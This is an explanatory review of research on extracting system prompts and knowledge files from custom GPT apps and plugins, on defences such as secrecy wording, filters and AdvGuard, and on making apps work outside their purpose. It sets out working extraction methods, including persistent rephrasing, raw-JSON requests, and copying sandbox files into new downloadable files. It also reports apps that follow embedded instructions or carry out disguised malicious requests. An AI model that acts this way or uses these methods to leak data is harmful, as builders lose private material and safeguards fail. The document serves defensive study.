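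Persistence helps more when the attacker can change the request. Yu and colleagues had four experts attack two test apps, with 10 attempts each per app. Both apps carried a popular secrecy instruction, but only one had the code-running tool. Five of the eight attacks succeeded, but only one within the three attempts allowed in the main study.

### What counted as a leak

Wei and colleagues counted a reply as a leak if it contained OpenAI's stock sentence. A script can easily check for this, but a reply can contain the sentence without revealing anything private. Yu and colleagues print a reply that gives the stock opening and stops just before the builder's own instructions, and they tried again when this happened. The successful leak that Su and colleagues print has a similar problem, since it consists of OpenAI's standard instructions for ChatGPT and its image tool.

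None of the six teams had the builders' original prompts, so they needed other ways to check what they had extracted. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt three apps from the extracted text and sent the same extraction request to each copy and its original. The replies were nearly identical, which shows that the request can recover a prompt accurately. However, if an original app had replied with an invented prompt, a copy built from that prompt would have matched too. More usefully, the copies also described their functions in much the same words as the originals, while other apps with similar names did not.

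Wei and colleagues checked their results more thoroughly. They extracted the prompts of 500 apps three times each, and about 80% of the results agreed closely. They also used the extracted text to rebuild 50 of the apps that had needed handwritten requests, then put each app's suggested opening questions to both the copy and the original. The copies' answers had a semantic similarity of 0.81 to the originals' answers, compared with 0.83 between two answers from the same original. The extracted text was therefore good enough to copy how these apps handled ordinary questions, though some of it may have been incomplete. Most of the leaks in these studies were probably real, but the percentages don't show how many prompts were extracted in full.

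### Whether the builder wanted secrecy

The builder of a free recipe app may not care who reads its instructions, whereas the travel agency wanted to keep its instructions private. Headline leak rates count both leaks equally.

Wei and colleagues found wording meant to protect the instructions in only 2,157 of their 10,000 apps. Simple requests extracted the instructions from 77.5% of these, and adding the disguised and handwritten requests raised the total to about 95%. By their counts, simple requests worked on all 7,843 apps without such wording. The agency should therefore give more weight to the 77.5% and 95% figures than to the headline 98.8%, which mostly describes apps with no protective wording. The comparison doesn't prove that the wording caused the difference, since builders who add it may also write more careful instructions in other ways.

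The harm also depends on what the prompt contains. A leaked instruction to be friendly and concise would hardly matter. But Yang and colleagues found a popular travel-planning app whose builder had put an API key for Amap, a mapping service, directly into the system prompt. An API key works like a password for software, so anyone who extracted the prompt could have used Amap at the builder's expense.

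### Newer models and plugins

No one seems to have published a repeat of these large GPT Store surveys on 2026 models. In the closest study, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested real apps on several platforms, and more than 80% on each platform leaked their instructions. Their checks were stricter, so this figure probably includes fewer invented prompts than a count based on a single reply.

Other 2026 work tests models instead of published apps. In *Just Ask*, Zheng and colleagues needed an average of 2.8 turns per model to extract system prompts from 41 models, and *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* reports leaks from eight in ten models. These results suggest that newer models still leak, but they can't show how many app builders put secrets in their prompts or protect them well.

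There doesn't seem to be a store-wide survey of plugins either, though some researchers have begun to study the skills that plugins can contain. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) tested extraction on three commercial agent systems and five models. *SEEK* (2026) notes that earlier leakage research mostly concerned system prompts, and that some existing tests on skills used publicly available ones. Tests on public skills can show that a skill is extractable, but not how often skills leak when their builders meant to keep them private.

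A survey of plugins would also need a broader definition of a leak. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) describes a way to infer a hidden skill from how an agent carries out ordinary tasks, without asking for its instructions. A competitor could try something similar on the travel agency's app by running many hotel searches and noting which hotels it checks first. The competitor could then work out that the app prefers partner hotels, even if the app never repeats a word of its prompt.

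## How uploaded files leak

The platform has to store a knowledge file, search it and sometimes open it with code. Each of these steps can leak something, and some of the leaks don't require an attacker to manipulate the model. In some ways a knowledge file should still be easier to protect than a system prompt, because the model reads the whole prompt in every conversation but may need only a few lines of a 300-page handbook.

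### From upload to answer

When a builder uploads a text document, the platform keeps the original and prepares a searchable version. OpenAI hasn't published exactly how custom GPTs do this, but *File Search*, its guide to a similar tool for developers, describes the usual method. Software extracts the text, cuts it into passages called chunks and calculates an embedding for each.

Suppose a customer asks the travel app for a quiet hotel in Lisbon. The software rewrites her question to suit a search and, if it is complicated, splits it into several searches. It looks for passages with similar words and passages with similar embeddings, so it can find "rooms away from the street" even though she wrote "quiet". It then ranks the results and adds the best ones to the model's prompt.

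According to OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, ChatGPT Enterprise puts as much relevant text from an uploaded file as it can next to the user's prompt and uses search to reach the rest. A short document could therefore end up in the conversation in full.

Spreadsheets are usually handled differently. The same page lists them among the files that ChatGPT Enterprise processes with Code Interpreter, OpenAI's tool for running code. The model writes a short program that opens the file in the sandbox and returns a result. The sandbox therefore needs a copy of the entire file. The agency's rates are in a spreadsheet, so its app would probably work this way.

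An attacker might learn only that the agency has a file called "Lisbon net rates". An attacker who obtained passages from the file would see some of the rates, and one who obtained the original file would see all of them, along with any columns and notes that the app never uses.

### Five routes out

In *When GPT Spills the Tea* (ACL 2025), Shen, Shen and colleagues looked for leaks along this whole path. In July 2024 they collected the store's listing data for 651,022 custom GPTs. Of these, 154,870 (about 24%) had knowledge files, with an average of four each. The researchers also tried to talk to the 1,000 most used GPTs and 500 random ones. They succeeded with 1,466 and recorded the messages that passed between the browser and OpenAI's servers during each conversation.

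| Route | What leaked | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Store listing data | Number of files, their types and ID codes | Throughout the listing data |
| First message of a conversation | Titles, types, sizes and ID codes | No separate rate; the message opens every conversation |
| Messages from the search tool | Titles and full text | 55.3% of files in the tested apps |
| Sandbox | The original files | 95.95% of apps with code execution (284 of 296), none of the 154 without it |
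| Asking the app | Titles and some contents | Titles 84.2% accurate with code execution, 65.4% without |

The first three routes share a design mistake. OpenAI's servers sent the browser more information than the page displayed, so anyone who inspected their own browser's traffic could read the extra information. Instructing the model to keep it secret couldn't prevent this, because the model didn't control what the servers sent. In 2023, Yu and colleagues found file names in the data that OpenAI's servers returned about a GPT, and OpenAI restricted access to them. By the time of the later study, that data no longer included the names, but the first message of each conversation did.

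The search tool leaked the most text. It returned whole files, starting with an app's smallest and stopping once the total reached about 100,000 tokens, so short documents were the most exposed. It leaked 89% of Word documents, compared with 51% of PDFs. Spreadsheets aren't among the affected file types, so the agency's rates probably wouldn't have leaked through it.

Only the last route in the table depends entirely on what the model writes. Shen and colleagues already had the true titles from the other routes, so they could check the apps' answers. Some apps listed only part of their files, and others named files that didn't exist. Store-wide surveys that treat a file name in a reply as proof of a leak may therefore have counted some nonexistent files as leaked.

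### Downloading the original

When custom GPTs were new, a user could often download an uploaded file by asking for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023) describes a GPT from Levels.fyi, a company that analyses salaries. Levels.fyi had uploaded a spreadsheet of pay at technology companies so that the GPT could draw charts from it, and users could download the spreadsheet. Within days OpenAI added a warning to the upload page that users could download files if code execution was on.

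OpenAI later introduced an access check. The builder could still download the original file, but anyone else who tried got an error message. This limit was enforced, but only for requests for the original file.

The check had a gap, which Shen and colleagues describe as privilege escalation, meaning that someone gains a permission their account shouldn't have. Code in the sandbox had to be able to read the knowledge files, and users had to be able to download files that the code produced, such as charts. The platform protected the stored original but not new files with the same contents. An ordinary user could therefore get the app to copy the contents into a new file and then download it.

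The researchers tested this on 450 randomly chosen GPTs with knowledge files. It worked on 284 of the 296 that had code execution, and retrieved 1,177 of those apps' 1,266 files. From this they estimate that about 80,000 GPTs, with almost 389,000 files, were at risk. Code execution was more common in the sample than in the store (66% of the tested apps had it, compared with 54% of all apps with files). But the attack worked so consistently that a more representative sample would probably give a similar result.

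In six of the 12 failures, the app couldn't produce a download link for any file. In the other six, the model followed its builder's instructions not to reveal the files. Those instructions protected only the original files, because their contents were still accessible through the search tool.

OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' report. Their paper doesn't mention a fix, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced one since. It may have fixed the flaw without saying so, but builders whose GPTs are still running should assume that users can download the files they uploaded.

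A complete fix would be difficult without removing useful features. The platform could block exact copies of a knowledge file, but a program can get around this by converting the file to another format or rearranging its columns. Software can't easily distinguish a legitimate summary table from a stolen spreadsheet, since both are new files containing the builder's data.

### What was in the files

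Shen and colleagues reviewed 566 of the PDFs they had obtained and classed 163 (28.8%) as infringing copyright because each had an explicit notice against copying. These included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, training material for certification exams that cost more than $2,000, and internal documents from a listed company valued at about $400 million.

The 28.8% applies only to the reviewed PDFs, although the paper's summary gives it as a share of the leaked files. The share that copyright protects would be higher, because the researchers classed lecture slides and research papers as potentially legitimate. A notice doesn't show that the builder lacked permission, since a company can upload its own manual. The figure does show that many builders had uploaded documents that someone, though not always the builder, had reason to keep from circulating freely.

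### What builders can do about it

The researchers tried three secrecy instructions taken from real GPTs. They paired each with three ordinary system prompts and also used each alone, and they put four test files in each app. The table shows the share of files they could still download.

| System prompt | First secrecy instruction | Second secrecy instruction | Third secrecy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
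| None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Tea expert | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Web developer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Socratic questioner | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The first instruction, which was long and strict, worked perfectly by itself but not once the app had another task. The third did best, perhaps because it ruled out downloading and copying files. Each app had only four files, so the 25% is a single file. Still, testing the first instruction by itself would have badly misled a builder, so it makes sense to test the finished app.

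Shen and colleagues also suggest uploading about 100,000 tokens of meaningless text, so that the search tool reaches its limit before it gets to the real files. They report no test of this, and it would do little to protect a short document. The tool started with the smallest files, so each decoy would have to be smaller than the file it protected. A GPT holds 20 files, so a builder hiding a 5,000-token document could add at most 19 decoys. These would total less than 95,000 tokens, and the real document would still fit under the limit.

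Switching off code execution is more dependable. It removes the tool that produces downloadable files, which is why none of the 154 apps without it leaked an original file this way. But users can still extract a file's text. All four experts in Yu and colleagues' study did so, in between one and eight attempts, from a test app that had no code execution and was instructed to refuse download requests.

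Turning the tool off also makes the app less useful, because it can no longer run calculations or draw charts. Levels.fyi would have lost the charts it uploaded its spreadsheet to produce. OpenAI also notes that some file types are available only with the tool on. The agency could save its rates as a text document instead, but search is much worse at comparing every hotel in a long list than at finding a passage. The document would also be one of the types that leaked through the search tool.

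### Facts the app may state and documents it must keep

An app that has to quote from a file can't keep it completely secret, even if the software has no flaws. Every correct answer reveals something about the file, and a patient user can collect the answers. Shen and colleagues found that Poe makes this easy because its apps have a "View sources" button that shows users the titles and text of the files behind an answer. The button helps users check answers, but it also lets competitors read the files. The researchers' test bot on another platform, FlowGPT, refused every request about its files.

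Quoted text is also hard to remove. OpenAI's *How do I delete files I upload?* explains that a file's content remains accessible in a conversation as long as the conversation exists. If the agency noticed a leak and deleted its rates file, any rates already in a competitor's chat would stay there.

Instead of asking how to keep the rates file secret, the agency could ask which parts of it the app needs. The file might contain four kinds of information:

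| Information | Does the customer need it? | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel names, addresses and facilities | Yes | A knowledge file |
| The customer's price for particular dates | Yes, when she asks | The agency's server, which returns one price per request |
| The rate that the hotel charges the agency | No | The same server, which uses it to calculate the price |
| Notes on negotiations with hotels | No | Somewhere the app can't reach |

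With this arrangement the model never reads a negotiated rate, so no request can make it repeat one. However, the agency needs a server to do the calculation and somebody to maintain it. That would be a waste of money for a public list of museum opening hours.

A competitor could still ask for prices one at a time. A full list for 300 hotels over 52 weeks would take 15,600 requests, and the server could limit how many it accepts from one account. The agency's costs could also leak indirectly. If the agency always takes 12% of the price as its margin, a customer who extracts that rule from the system prompt can work out that a room quoted at €150 costs the agency €132. To prevent this, the agency would have to keep the margin on the server as well, or vary it.

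### Reference files in plugins

In its current advice for plugins, *Build skills*, OpenAI similarly tells builders to put policies, examples and background material in a skill's reference folder, and templates in another folder. Live data and authorisation belong on the MCP server that the plugin connects to. OpenAI doesn't promise on that page that reference files will stay hidden from the plugin's users.

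OpenAI's guide *Plugins* more bluntly tells developers who run agents through the company's programming interface to keep secrets out of plugin files and archives. The advice appears in a passage about sign-in details, but it applies equally to the agency's rates. When a developer uploads a plugin to an OpenAI-hosted environment, OpenAI unpacks the files there for the agent to use. The environment then contains the full text of any reference file, much as the old sandbox did with a knowledge file.

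Moving the rates to a server helps only if the server limits what it returns. OpenAI's guidelines for published plugins require a tool to return only data that is directly relevant to the user's request. A tool that answered a question about one Lisbon hotel with the whole price list would break this rule and put the list back in the conversation.

Migration makes this choice urgent for builders whose old GPTs have knowledge files. *How to Create a Custom GPT (2026)* (Leviim, 2026) reports that OpenAI asks builders to review the migrated reference files before relying on the plugin. The agency should remove the negotiated rates before it shares the plugin, since it can't recall a copy a customer has already downloaded.

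## How instructions can be protected, and how well it works

A leak can be stopped at several points. The builder can add secrecy wording to the system prompt. Software can check the user's question before it reaches the model, or check the reply before the user sees it. A developer can train the model to refuse. The last option is to replace the prompt with something that has the same effect on the model but that a person can't understand.

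The builder of a custom GPT can protect its instructions only through their wording. The travel agency can't put its own software between ChatGPT and its customers or retrain the model. To use the other defences, it would have to run its own chatbot outside ChatGPT or wait for OpenAI to apply them.

### Secrecy wording

Wu and colleagues rebuilt some popular GPTs from the text they had extracted, so that they could edit the prompts and test wording meant to keep them secret. They added a statement that the prompt was protected, a short list of common extraction tricks, and a decoy text for the model to give anyone who asked for its instructions. They also added a separate instruction not to reveal the names of the model's tools and files.

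Before the change, the best attack method extracted 96.3% of the prompts. Afterwards, none of the 13 methods extracted any. Leaks about tools that builders had added fell from 100% to 7.4% when the request came from the user, and to 22.2% when it came through another program that the app could read.

These percentages are consistent with a sample of 27 apps, which is so small that the true leak rate could be as high as about 10% even if none of the tested apps leaked. A bigger problem is that Wu and colleagues tested the wording with the same collection of attacks they used to write it. They also left its effect on usefulness to future work. For example, an app that must never name its files might refuse to tell a customer which document a baggage rule comes from.

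Wu and colleagues also suggest changing the stock opening of every GPT's instructions, which only OpenAI could do.

Sahu and colleagues took a more general approach that didn't list particular encodings. Before testing, they had a reasoning model rewrite each system prompt, turning a loose request for secrecy into explicit rules. Under these rules, the model being tested must not reveal any part of the secret, must refuse requests that would expose it indirectly, and must put secrecy above anything the user asks for. The table shows how often the models leaked when asked for their instructions in the configuration format that had worked so well before.

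| Model | Leaks before rewriting | Leaks after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.7% | 63.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 89.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 84.8% | 34.8% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Mistral Small | 65.5% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.9% | 4.3% |
| Granite 4.0 | 50.0% | 29.4% |

The same kind of rewriting nearly stopped the leaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4.1-mini still leaked from most prompts. On LLaMA-3-8B, some attacks became slightly more successful. One attack, which replaces letters with similar-looking numbers and symbols, worked on 60.9% of prompts before the rewriting and 65.2% after. A builder who tests wording on one model therefore can't assume it will work on another, which matters in ChatGPT because users can switch models.

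The study measured leaks but not whether the rewritten prompts still served their original purpose. The same model wrote the new rules and judged the leaks, although people checked a sample of its judgements. Sahu and colleagues also noticed that adding one word to a request could greatly change how often it worked, so no builder can test every phrasing that might matter.

Even a brief instruction can help. Li and colleagues told their GPT-4o chatbot to ignore requests for its instructions and then ran the ExtraHero attack against it. The share of key terms that ExtraHero recovered fell from 49.9% to 14.6%. The similarity in meaning between the recovered text and the original prompt fell much less, from 81.4 to 72.6 out of 100, so the attack still recovered the general idea of the prompt but lost most of the details.

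Li and colleagues write that all the attacks became much weaker, but in their results two weak attacks recovered slightly more key terms with the instruction in place (up from 1.1% to 1.8% and from 5.4% to 7.4%). The differences are probably noise. But both attacks work out the prompt from the chatbot's answers to ordinary questions, and an instruction to refuse requests for the prompt gives the model no reason to refuse those questions.

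*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) found that placing a system prompt after the user's message worked best against attacks that fill the conversation with invented exchanges. But the models then often repeated the system prompt before answering, which leaked the protective instructions.

### Attackers who change their approach

The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence, and Li and colleagues say that none of their attacks was designed to get around one. They also ended an attack and counted it as a failure once the chatbot recognised it and refused. This rule favoured the defender, because a real attacker would rephrase the question and try again.

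In what security researchers call adaptive testing, the attacker learns how the defence works, or at least gets many chances to find out, and revises the attack after each failure. Without this, a test mostly shows that a defence stops attacks that predate it, while the travel agency's competitor could devise new ones.

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes how Quarkslab, a security company, got a customer's support assistant to leak information about itself during testing before its public release. The team asked the assistant about itself in a dozen different ways, and the first 129 attempts failed, so a test that stopped after 100 would have found no leaks.

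The team then stopped asking the assistant about itself and instead asked for answers as raw JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. The first such attempt failed too, but attempt 131 extracted some information. By the end of the exercise, after more than 200 attempts, the assistant had disclosed how its internal agents were organised, which tools it called and with what values, the output of its safety classifier, and procedures written for support staff.

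The assistant never disclosed its system prompt, but it did leak other text it could read. For instance, when a customer asks about an insurance claim, the assistant looks it up with a tool and normally summarises the result. If she asks for the raw data, it may copy out the whole result, including fields she was never meant to see.

El Yadini didn't know which model the customer used, so he reproduced the leaks using GPT-4.1-mini in a mock-up of a health insurer's assistant. The mock-up's server passed whatever the model wrote straight to the user. The test shows how the attack works, but not how often it would succeed.

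### Checking the reply

El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. Rules in the system prompt depend on the model recognising a suspicious question, but these questions looked ordinary, so the problem first became visible in the reply.

That reasoning is sound, but the filter has to check for the right content. A common kind compares each reply with the system prompt and blocks it if they share too much text. It would have missed everything in the Quarkslab case, because the leaked text came from outside the system prompt. A filter that passed only the fields a customer should see would have worked much better. The company could also have prevented the leak of staff procedures by not giving the assistant access to them.

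Comparing text has other weaknesses. A filter may miss a prompt that has been translated or encoded, and harmless replies sometimes match the prompt. For example, the travel app's prompt includes an instruction to discuss only travel, so a filter might block the reply "I can discuss only travel". The platform also has to hold back at least part of each reply until the filter has checked it, which makes the app feel slower.

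In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested a more careful filter developed by another team. The filter uses the probabilities the model gave to the words of its reply to test whether the reply reveals the hidden prompt. If it seems to, the software discards the reply and has the model answer again with a dummy prompt. The attacker gets an ordinary answer instead of a refusal, which would have confirmed that the question was close to working. However, a customer who sets off the filter by accident gets an answer that ignores the builder's instructions.

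A filter also has to cover everything the model can write, not just its chat replies. Praetorian's *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives* describes extracting the system prompt from an assistant that could reply only with fixed templates.

### Checking the question

Software can also block a suspicious question before the model reads it. In 2025, *Proxy Barrier* proposed first sending each question to a second model, which is told only to repeat it. If the question contains instructions strong enough to distract the second model, the repetition will be wrong, and the software blocks the question. This stopped up to 98.8% of attacks, but it adds a model call to every message, and a polite request that the second model repeats correctly would get through.

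Checking questions one at a time also misses attacks spread over several turns. Nayan and colleagues built AdvGuard to look for these. It works in four stages:

1. A small language model, trained on examples of extraction attempts, gives each question a risk score from 0 to 1. The software blocks questions that score above 0.8.
2. If a question passes, the software links it to the most similar earlier question in the session, provided the two are similar enough. It sets this threshold using 10,000 ordinary questions.
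3. Linked questions form clusters. The software adds up the similarities in each cluster and picks out any with an unusually high total.
4. Another trained model examines how the links in that cluster are arranged and decides whether they look like an attack or like someone refining an innocent request. If it decides on an attack, the software blocks the rest of the session.

In the main tests, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of attack questions and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of ordinary ones. It added about 33 milliseconds to each question, which few users would notice.

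The researchers also tested AdvGuard against PLeak and against LeakAgent, which trains a model to write extraction requests. Both attacks could react to the replies they received, including refusals. With AdvGuard, at most 1% of prompts leaked exactly, compared with 73% to 95% without a defence. This was a harder test than the ones used for the secrecy wording. However, the researchers ran both attacks with standard settings rather than redesigning them to evade AdvGuard, and the targets were small or old open models.

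AdvGuard's last two stages start only when a cluster contains 30 questions, but most of the published apps in earlier surveys leaked after a single question. Against a short attack, AdvGuard therefore relies on its first stage. When Nayan and colleagues mixed attack questions with real conversations, that stage by itself caught only 69% of the attack questions. It caught at least 95% in some other collections of attacks.

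An attacker could also divide the questions among several accounts, but Nayan and colleagues excluded this tactic from their tests. They excluded attacks hidden in web pages and tool results too, because AdvGuard receives only what the user types.

### When attackers are rare

In the main AdvGuard tests, one question in ten was an attack. Hardly any real app has so many attackers, and this changes how useful an alarm is. The share of alarms that are real is:

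share of real alarms = (r × b) ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Here r is the share of attacks the detector catches, f is the share of ordinary questions it wrongly flags, and b is the share of all questions that are attacks. Suppose the travel agency ran its own chatbot with AdvGuard in front of it and received 100,000 questions. The first two rows of the table use AdvGuard's weakest result on mixed attacks hidden in real conversations (r = 98%, f = 3.4%). The third row uses its best result (r = 99.1%, f = 0.1%).

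| Attacks among the questions | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,800 of 10,000 | 3,060 | 76% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98 of 100 | 3,397 | 2.8% |
| 1 in 1,000, with the best result | 99 of 100 | 100 | 50% |

The detector is equally good in the first two rows, but when attacks are rare, the agency blocks about 35 innocent questions for every attack it catches. Some of these blocks would lock a customer out for the rest of her session.

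The false alarm rate matters most here, and it depends heavily on what people use the app for. AdvGuard flagged no ordinary questions in some tests, but it flagged about 3% of school maths problems. Hotel customers might also trigger false alarms. Someone comparing places to stay in Lisbon could ask 30 similar questions, enough for the cluster stages to start examining her.

An app could respond to an alarm more gently, perhaps by limiting how fast the user can send questions. This would annoy fewer customers but give a real attacker more chances. In the second row, two attacks still get through, and either one may extract the whole prompt.

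### Training the model to refuse

Developers can train a model to keep its system prompt private. This protects every app that runs on the model, including those whose builders have never thought about leaks.

The weakness is that training mainly covers attacks that developers already know. *You Can't Steal Nothing* (2025) supports this criticism with a simple new attack that extracted prompts from apps running on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models. The protection can also be narrow. Sahu and colleagues wrote 80 system prompts containing secrets, and only 46 consistently held up even against direct questions.

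Developers could train models to refuse more broadly, but those models would also refuse more innocent requests. A customer might ask the travel app to repeat its cancellation policy word for word, which the agency would be happy to share even though it is in the system prompt. The model often can't distinguish text like this from the parts of a prompt that the builder wants to keep private.

### Prompts that people can't read

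The defences so far leave the readable instructions where the model can repeat them. *ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with lists of numbers. Software normally turns each token of text into such a list before a language model processes it, but the lists don't have to correspond to real words. The method searches for lists that make the model do the same job as the original prompt but turn into something useless when an attacker gets the model to write them out.

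Papernotes' summary of the *ProxyPrompt* paper gives a protection rate of 94.7% across 264 configurations. *You Can't Steal Nothing* proposes a related method called system vectors, which stores the instructions as numbers inside the model's calculations, so the conversation contains no instructions for the model to repeat.

Both methods need much deeper access than a builder has on ChatGPT, where the instructions box accepts only text. They also make the prompt harder to maintain. If the agency changed its margin from 12% to 14%, it would have to repeat the search rather than just edit one number, and it would probably have to do so again whenever the platform replaced the model.

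Nayan and colleagues didn't test either of these, but they compared AdvGuard with an older method that also disguises the prompt. The table shows their results for Qwen 2.5, an open model that leaked heavily without protection. "Sandwich wording" means secrecy instructions placed both before and after the user's question. Similarity of meaning is scored from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Full prompt leaked to PLeak | Similarity of meaning | Full prompt leaked to LeakAgent | Similarity of meaning |
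|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0.99 | 98% | 0.99 |
| Sandwich wording | 91% | 0.94 | 95% | 0.99 |
| Filter that removes prompt text | 29% | 0.61 | 33% | 0.63 |
| Disguised prompt | 1% | 0.22 | 14% | 0.30 |
| Filter that answers again | 1% | 0.22 | 3% | 0.21 |
| AdvGuard | 2% | 0.21 | 9% | 0.25 |

The protective wording did almost nothing here, although Wu and colleagues' wording worked perfectly in their own tests. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, attacks and wording were all different. The gap is probably partly because PLeak and LeakAgent search for requests that work, while Wu and colleagues used a fixed list. The basic filter stopped most full copies but let a lot of the meaning through. The best three defences performed too similarly to rank firmly, and all of them need software that only the platform, or a builder running its own chatbot, can install.

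Hiding the text also doesn't hide what it makes the app do. A disguised prompt is meant to produce the same recommendations as a readable one, so a competitor could still use those recommendations to infer the preference for partner hotels.

### Whether a prompt should be a secret

Researchers disagree about whether system prompts are worth the effort of protecting. Li and colleagues call them a key form of intellectual property, since a competitor who extracts one can copy a service at almost no cost. Zhuang and colleagues point out that good prompts take extensive testing and expert knowledge. If the agency spent three months working out how to ask families about their holidays, it would reasonably object to a rival copying the result in an afternoon.

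The opposite view, that developers should not rely on keeping prompts secret, is nearly as old as the attacks. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports an argument that nobody should treat prompts as "secret sauce", because models give them away so easily. *System Prompt Leakage*, a guide by the security vendor A10 Networks, says that a prompt should never hold secrets or serve as a security control. It treats the disclosure itself as less dangerous than what it can reveal, such as a password or an access rule that only the model enforces. OWASP's widely used list of security risks for language model applications includes leakage as *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*.

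For passwords, API keys and access rules, the second view is clearly right, because one successful attack is enough to compromise them and even the best defences here let some attacks through. The builder can also move them from the prompt to a server with little harm to the app.

The agency's way of talking to families is different, because the model needs those instructions to do its job. A short secrecy instruction is worthwhile here, since it has almost no downside and may stop a casual copier. In Li and colleagues' test, this kind of wording cut the details that ExtraHero recovered by about 70%. But the agency should still expect a determined competitor to get the prompt, and it shouldn't protect the prompt so heavily that its customers suffer. Blocking 35 innocent questions to stop one attack would probably hurt the agency more than the leak would.

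Moving to a plugin could leave the instructions unprotected, since customers who receive the plugin as a ZIP file can open it and read them.

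## How an app is made to work outside its purpose

Some people who misuse an app want only to use the model behind it and don't care about its instructions. A student might use a travel agency's app to write an essay, for example, and the agency's instruction to discuss only travel may not stop him.

### A builder who takes abilities away

An ordinary booking website can do only what its developers programmed it to do, so no request will make it write an essay. An agency that builds a booking chatbot starts with a model that can already write essays, fix programs and discuss tax law, and it has to block most of those abilities. *Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a change in the developer's job, from implementing abilities to restricting them. Most builders add few abilities of their own. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous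 AI Agent System* (2026) cites an analysis which found that most custom agents rely on what the host platform provides.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues call the part that the builder keeps the app's capability space. Slightly simplified, their definition has two conditions:

P_M((a, t) | C) > 0 for every task t in T

P_M((a, t) | C) → 0 for every task t outside T, whatever the input a

M is the underlying model, C is the set of restrictions the builder adds, T is the set of tasks the app is for, and a is the user's input. P is the probability that the app completes the task. In words, the app has some chance of doing each of its own tasks and no chance of doing any others. If a user asks for something else, the app should reply that the request is out of bounds.

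The first condition is very weak, since an app that found a suitable hotel once in a thousand requests would meet it. The second is extremely demanding because it covers every possible input, including ones nobody has thought of yet. It also assumes that someone knows what T is. The travel app should obviously find hotels, but the agency has probably never decided whether the app should explain visa rules or write a poem for a honeymoon card.

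### Downgrade, upgrade and jailbreak

Zhang, Cui and colleagues describe three ways in which this boundary can fail.

In a capability downgrade, an attacker makes the app get its own task wrong. The paper's main example is a cryptocurrency firm that uses a model to check its operators' actions. A dishonest operator describes a theft in a way that makes the model classify it as normal. Similarly, a hotel with no lift could add text to its description that makes the travel app recommend it to a wheelchair user. The model does not break its general safety rules in either case.

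In a capability upgrade, the app does tasks it was never meant for, such as writing the student's essay. In a capability jailbreak, the app's limits and the model's safety rules both fail, and in principle the attacker can get the app to do anything.

A well-known example of an upgrade involved a translation feature on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network also called Rednote. In January 2025, more than three million English-speaking users joined because of a possible US ban on TikTok, and within days the company added the feature, which ran on a language model. TechNode's *Xiaohongshu rolls out AI-powered translation feature likely using GPT-4* (2025) describes a comment that said "I love you" and then asked for the system's parameters. The feature translated the first part and answered the second, replying that the model was GPT-4. Xiaohongshu didn't confirm this, and models often misidentify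 themselves.

Few apps have a clearer boundary than this translator, which should translate an instruction and never follow it. Zhang, Cui and colleagues call the case the first real-world exploitation of such an app through social media. The misuse seems to have been mostly play. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (He, 2026) collected 6,723 comments on the company's posts about the feature and closely examined a sample of those written to test it. People mostly tried greetings, single words, slang and codes, and only a few wrote prompts. The platform later restricted this. Neither source gives a figure for what the misuse cost.

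### What popular apps would do

To find out how common these failures are, Zhang, Cui and colleagues first collected listing data on 807,207 apps in 2024. Of these, 576,952 were custom GPTs, 187,115 came from Coze, 22,638 from Baidu's AgentBuilder and 20,502 from Poe.

The researchers could read builders' prompts only on AgentBuilder, where 11,176 were public. Of these, 43.41% set no limits on what the app should do. A model scored the prompts, and volunteers who checked 100 of its scores judged 92 accurate. The 43.41% figure may not hold for other platforms, where builders have different tools and habits.

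Some builders also leave in abilities they probably never noticed. AgentBuilder added certain plugins by default, and 258 apps had one for Baidu's maps. The researchers judged that 117 of these apps, including one for divorce counselling, did not need it.

The team then tested the 50 most popular apps on each platform, 199 in total because one was no longer available. They gave each app tasks from 20 categories, such as law, shopping and programming, and a model judged whether it had completed them. Because neighbouring categories overlap, the researchers counted an app as upgraded only if it did tasks from at least 15 of them. They also sent malicious requests, first plainly and then disguised with known jailbreak techniques. If an app refused, they repeated the request, and the app passed only if it refused three times.

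| Platform | Apps tested | Did tasks from 15 or more categories | Did a malicious task in disguise | Did one without disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 50 | 49 | 46 | 0 |
| Coze | 50 | 35 | 47 | 13 |
| AgentBuilder | 49 | 33 | 47 | 0 |
| Poe | 50 | 27 | 38 | 4 |
| Total | 199 | 144 (72%) | 178 (89%) | 17 (9%) |

The headline figure of 178 affected apps counts only those that carried out disguised malicious requests, although the paper's summary describes them as apps that could either do tasks from more than 15 categories or do something malicious. On the GPT Store, 49 apps failed the category test and 46 failed the malicious-request test, so at least 49 failed one or the other, and the total across the four platforms must be at least 181. A jailbroken app is defined as one that will do any task, but the test counted an app as jailbroken if it did one malicious task.

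A bigger problem with the upgrade figure is that the researchers didn't know what most of these apps were for. Popular apps usually hide their prompts, so the team inferred each app's purpose from its category. A general writing assistant that helps with a legal letter and a shopping list may be doing what its builder wanted. If builders elsewhere are like those on AgentBuilder, many of the 144 apps had no limit to break.

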